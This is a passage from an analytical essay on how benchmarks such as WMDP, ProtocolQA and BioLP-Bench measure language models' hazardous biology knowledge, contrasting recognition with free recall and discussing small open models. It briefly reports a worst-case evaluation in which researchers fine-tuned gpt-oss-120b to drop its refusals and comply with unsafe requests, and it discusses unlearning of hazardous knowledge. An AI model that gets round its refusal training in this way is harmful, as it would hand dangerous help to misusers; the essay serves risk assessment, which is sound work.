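| 70% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% |

The gap between recognition and recall also compounds. If a model recognizes 90% of the details but can recall only 70%, it is about 1.3 times as likely to recognize a single detail as to recall it, but about 150 times as likely to recognize all twenty as to recall them all. A gap that looks modest on a benchmark could therefore make a very large difference to someone who needs the whole procedure and has no list of options to choose from.

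These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the details of a procedure aren't independent. A model tends to get most details right for a method it has read about many times, and most of them wrong for one it has barely seen. In the extreme case, a model that knew 70% of procedures perfectly and nothing about the rest would score 70% on both single details and whole procedures. A score on separate questions doesn't show where between 0.08% and 70% a real model's success rate on whole procedures falls.

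A knowledgeable user can also correct mistakes. If the user notices and fixes a share $c$ of them, the chance of ending up with a correct procedure becomes

$$\left(a+(1-a)\,c\right)^n$$

If a model gets each detail right 70% of the time and a procedure has twenty details, a user who fixes half of the model's mistakes succeeds 4% of the time, and one who fixes nine in ten succeeds 54% of the time. But someone who can fix nine mistakes in ten already knows most of the procedure. For a novice, the fraction of mistakes fixed, $c$, is close to zero.

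Asking the same question repeatedly may not help the novice much. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge. Taking the model's most common answer over several attempts at each question didn't improve accuracy, presumably because the model makes many of the same mistakes each time.

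In Meta's tests of hacking skills, models did much better on individual steps than on whole tasks. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes giving four models ten practice computers to break into, with each break-in divided into intermediate steps. When a model failed a step, the testers gave it the correct result and let it continue. Counting each model's best attempt out of ten, the models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps on average, but none fully compromised any of the computers. Hacking depends on more than remembered facts, so this is only an analogy for laboratory work.

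### WMDP's check against more hazardous questions

Li and colleagues checked whether WMDP's scores carry over to more dangerous knowledge. They used a private set of 122 biology questions, which they had removed while writing the benchmark because the questions contained sensitive information. They tested Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B on this set before and after applying a method meant to remove hazardous knowledge. On the first release of WMDP's biology questions, the method lowered Zephyr's score from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi's from 76.3% to 30.9%. Both models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after.

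These two models' knowledge of the withheld questions did not differ much from their knowledge of the published ones. This is useful evidence for a developer who might worry about a large gap in either direction.

Li and colleagues go further and write that models with lower WMDP scores are "less capable for malicious use". The experiment doesn't show that, because it didn't test either model on any task resembling misuse. The private questions were also multiple choice with letter scoring, so if that format overstates what a model could write, it does so on both sets.

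The comparison is also limited because the removal method lowered Zephyr's scores on ordinary virology questions too, so scores on almost any set of questions from that part of biology would probably have fallen. A stronger test would compare many unaltered models of different abilities. The private set also has only 122 questions. On a set that small, 95% of blind guessers score between 17% and 33%, so a model that seems to be guessing could know the answers to about 12 of the most sensitive questions.

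### Open-ended biology tests

Developers of large models have started using tests closer to what a misuser would want from a model. Wallace and colleagues used several of them to estimate the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives further details.

| Test | What the model has to do | Form of answer | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
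| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (108 questions) | Explain how to fix a published procedure containing an added error, given the failed result | Short answer, graded by GPT-4o | 19 scientists with PhDs: median 42%, 80th percentile 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench (52 procedures, three questions each) | Do the same for procedures that aren't available online | Short answer | 12 scientists with PhDs: 80th percentile 36.4% |
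| Gryphon Free Response | Answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | Long answer, graded by a language model with a detailed rubric | Experts: about 20% |
| World-Class Biology (70 questions) | Answer research questions that only a few specialists could | Free answer, graded with a rubric | PhD biologists: average below 14%, on a later version |

ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice test. OpenAI removed the options, which it says makes the test harder and more realistic. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves and changed several steps in any that came from a publication, so a model can't simply have memorized them.

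None of the models that OpenAI tested reached the median expert's score on ProtocolQA, and none reached the 80th percentile on TroubleshootingBench. But all of them beat the experts' 80th percentile score of 63% on a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge. A developer who saw only the multiple-choice result might conclude that the models were better laboratory advisers than most specialists.

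The tests cover different questions, so the contrast doesn't measure the gap between recognition and recall. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench also supply the procedure and require the model to work out what went wrong, which takes diagnosis as well as memory. Some of the models could search the web, so a correct free-response answer wasn't always free recall.

Large models can do well even when they have to write the answer themselves. On Gryphon Free Response, the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues then trained a copy to comply with unsafe requests and to search the web for biological information, and it scored higher than the experts. A tester who took the refusals for ignorance would have badly underestimated the model. The other three tests mostly avoid this problem because their questions are harmless enough that the model rarely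 refuses.

### Does a high WMDP score predict useful help?

Meta tested four models on both WMDP and BioLP-Bench, an open-ended test in which a model must find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail. The test also contains harmless changes that the model should ignore, and a language model grades the answers.

| Model | WMDP biology | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 15.9% |
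| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 12.5% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 17.7% |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are nearly tied on WMDP but 9 points apart on BioLP-Bench. Code World Model comes last on WMDP but second on BioLP-Bench, where its lead over Qwen3-Coder is too large to be noise. Code World Model and gpt-oss-120b were both trained to reason before answering, which probably helps more with finding a mistake than with remembering a fact. Four models aren't enough to estimate a correlation, but among models that all score fairly high on WMDP, the score is evidently a poor guide to which is better at troubleshooting.

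Even recognition seems to become much harder when a question has several parts. On Meta's own biology questions, the four models scored 70% to 77% when one option was correct, and 29% to 42% on a separate set with several correct options. Much of this drop could come from compounding errors, since a model that judges each of five statements correctly 80% of the time, independently, gets all five right only 33% of the time.

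The most realistic evidence comes from people using a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from Beam's developer, Reflection, describes a trial in which 20 people with no science degree had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. They could use only the model assigned to them and did no laboratory work. An expert graded the plans against 14 criteria. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3, another large open model. Yet Beam had scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of 13 models and about twice the reference score for human experts.

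Compounding alone can't explain the zeros. Most of the points were for meeting individual criteria, so a plan with one good part should have scored something. Refusals may explain some of the zeros. In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests and Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. The trial's scores don't show whether a plan failed because the model refused or because its advice was bad. Someone who had removed Beam's refusal training might have done better. With ten people per model, one unusually persistent or skilled participant can also change the average a lot. A single Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points.

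### gpt-oss-20b and its larger sibling

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b together with gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token, so it is much larger than a phone model. Wallace and colleagues ran their biology tests on gpt-oss-120b because it is more capable, so results on harmless tests are the best available guide to how gpt-oss-20b might differ.

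SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and PersonQA of factual questions about people. HealthBench grades replies in realistic health conversations. The last column of the table shows the smaller model's score divided by the larger model's, with scores on the two multiple-choice tests first corrected for guessing.

| Test | Format | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
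| MMLU | Multiple choice | 90.0% | 85.3% | 93% |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 80.1% | 71.5% | 84% |
| HealthBench | Conversation | 57.6% | 42.5% | 74% |
| PersonQA | Short answer | 29.8% | 15.5% | 52% |
| SimpleQA | Short answer | 16.8% | 6.7% | 40% |
| HealthBench Hard | Conversation | 30.0% | 10.8% | 36% |

gpt-oss-20b scores nearly as high as the larger model on MMLU, which is multiple choice, but less than half as high on SimpleQA. If hazardous biology behaves similarly, the two models would look much closer on WMDP than in their free answers. The MMLU and SimpleQA results fit the prediction that the ratio of recognition to recall rises as models shrink. But SimpleQA probably tests rarer facts than MMLU does, and a model can sometimes reason its way to an MMLU answer it doesn't remember. Either could produce the same pattern even if small models have no special difficulty with recall.

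Refusals and other non-answers explain little of the drop on SimpleQA. The smaller model answered 91% of the questions wrongly and left about 2% unanswered, compared with 78% and 5% for the larger one. Non-answers matter more on PersonQA, where the smaller model left about 31% of the questions unanswered and the larger one 21%. On the questions they tried to answer, the smaller model was right 23% of the time and the larger one 38%. The smaller model's accuracy was therefore 60% of the larger one's, compared with 52% when unanswered questions are included.

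A model that answers almost everything and is usually wrong is of little use to someone who can't check its answers. For a novice, the wrong answers on SimpleQA would be worse than no answers, because they would look the same as the right ones.

### What developers publish about small models

OpenAI's choice to test only the larger model in depth is reasonable as a safety measure. A smaller model from the same family usually knows less, as in the families compared in the previous section, so if the larger model is safe to release, the smaller one very likely is too. But testing the larger model gives only an upper limit on what gpt-oss-20b knows. It doesn't help interpret a WMDP score for a small model that has no larger version, or whose larger version turns out to be dangerous.

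Google instead judged the knowledge of its Gemma 3 family, which includes small models, from the closed-ended questions described earlier. An older practice is to report how often a model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues cite the 2024 papers on Gemma and Llama 3 as examples and object that refusal rates apply only to the released version, which an attacker can retrain.

The outside tests of small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models discussed earlier measured recognition or used cloze scoring. Tests that grade free answers to hazardous-knowledge questions have mostly been run on models too big for a phone.

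Meta and Reflection both used WMDP when deciding whether to release a model, though both models are too large to fit on a phone. Meta compared its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model with three larger open models on WMDP and a range of other tests, found that it generally did no better, and concluded that releasing it would add no catastrophic risk beyond what already existed. Reflection's much larger Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's chemistry questions, towards the low end of the models compared, and Reflection rated its chemical-weapons risk as limited.

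Reflection had much richer evidence for biology than for chemistry. For biology, it used free answers, tests where the model used software tools, and the trial with novices. For chemistry, its main test of knowledge was WMDP, supplemented by an outside evaluation. On World-Class Biology, Reflection reported the score both with refusals counted as wrong (37.9%) and with refusals left out (39.8%). Developers of small models could easily do the same.

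Both companies were asking whether a new model would be more dangerous than models already available, so they needed WMDP to rank models correctly more than to measure their knowledge exactly. If a small model can recall a smaller share of what it recognizes than larger models can, it might look more dangerous than it is when compared with them, which would be a fairly safe mistake. Trouble with the letter format would cause the opposite mistake, which is riskier.

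### When the user supplies the document

A serious objection to counting only free recall for these reasons is that a model may not need to remember a fact to help with it. As described earlier, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained answered biology questions well when given the relevant abstract. Many models can now search the web, and any user can paste in a document. On this view, a free-recall score near zero is weak evidence of what a model could do when given the right paper.

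Other results support the objection. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their model's improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a web browser. When Meta gave models a tool for searching a collection of scientific papers, their scores on questions about those papers rose dramatically. The models had to write their own search queries, so they helped find the documents as well as read them.

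O'Brien and colleagues themselves raise the main counterargument. If a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model. Their test design strengthens this point, because the multiple-choice questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract at hand. The experiment shows that a model without the knowledge can still find an answer in a short text, but not that the model would give a reader of that text anything new.

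A model would add more if the user had the document but couldn't understand it, had too many documents to read, or had followed the instructions and failed. BioLP-Bench comes close to the last case, because it supplies a procedure and asks for something the procedure doesn't state. The best of Meta's four models got only 25% of those questions right, and all four were far larger than a phone model. The models were unaided, and newer ones may well do better, but the results suggest that reading out an answer is much easier for a model than supplying what a document leaves out.

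Free recall matters most when the user has neither the document nor a way to search for it. Phone-sized models such as Google DeepMind's E2B and E4B, when run offline, can use only what they learned in training and what the user gives them. A developer of such a model would want both a free-recall score and a score with documents supplied. The test with documents should use questions that non-experts can't answer from the document alone. Researchers could run it on harmless laboratory procedures, giving one group the document and another the document and the model, and count how many more mistakes the second group finds.
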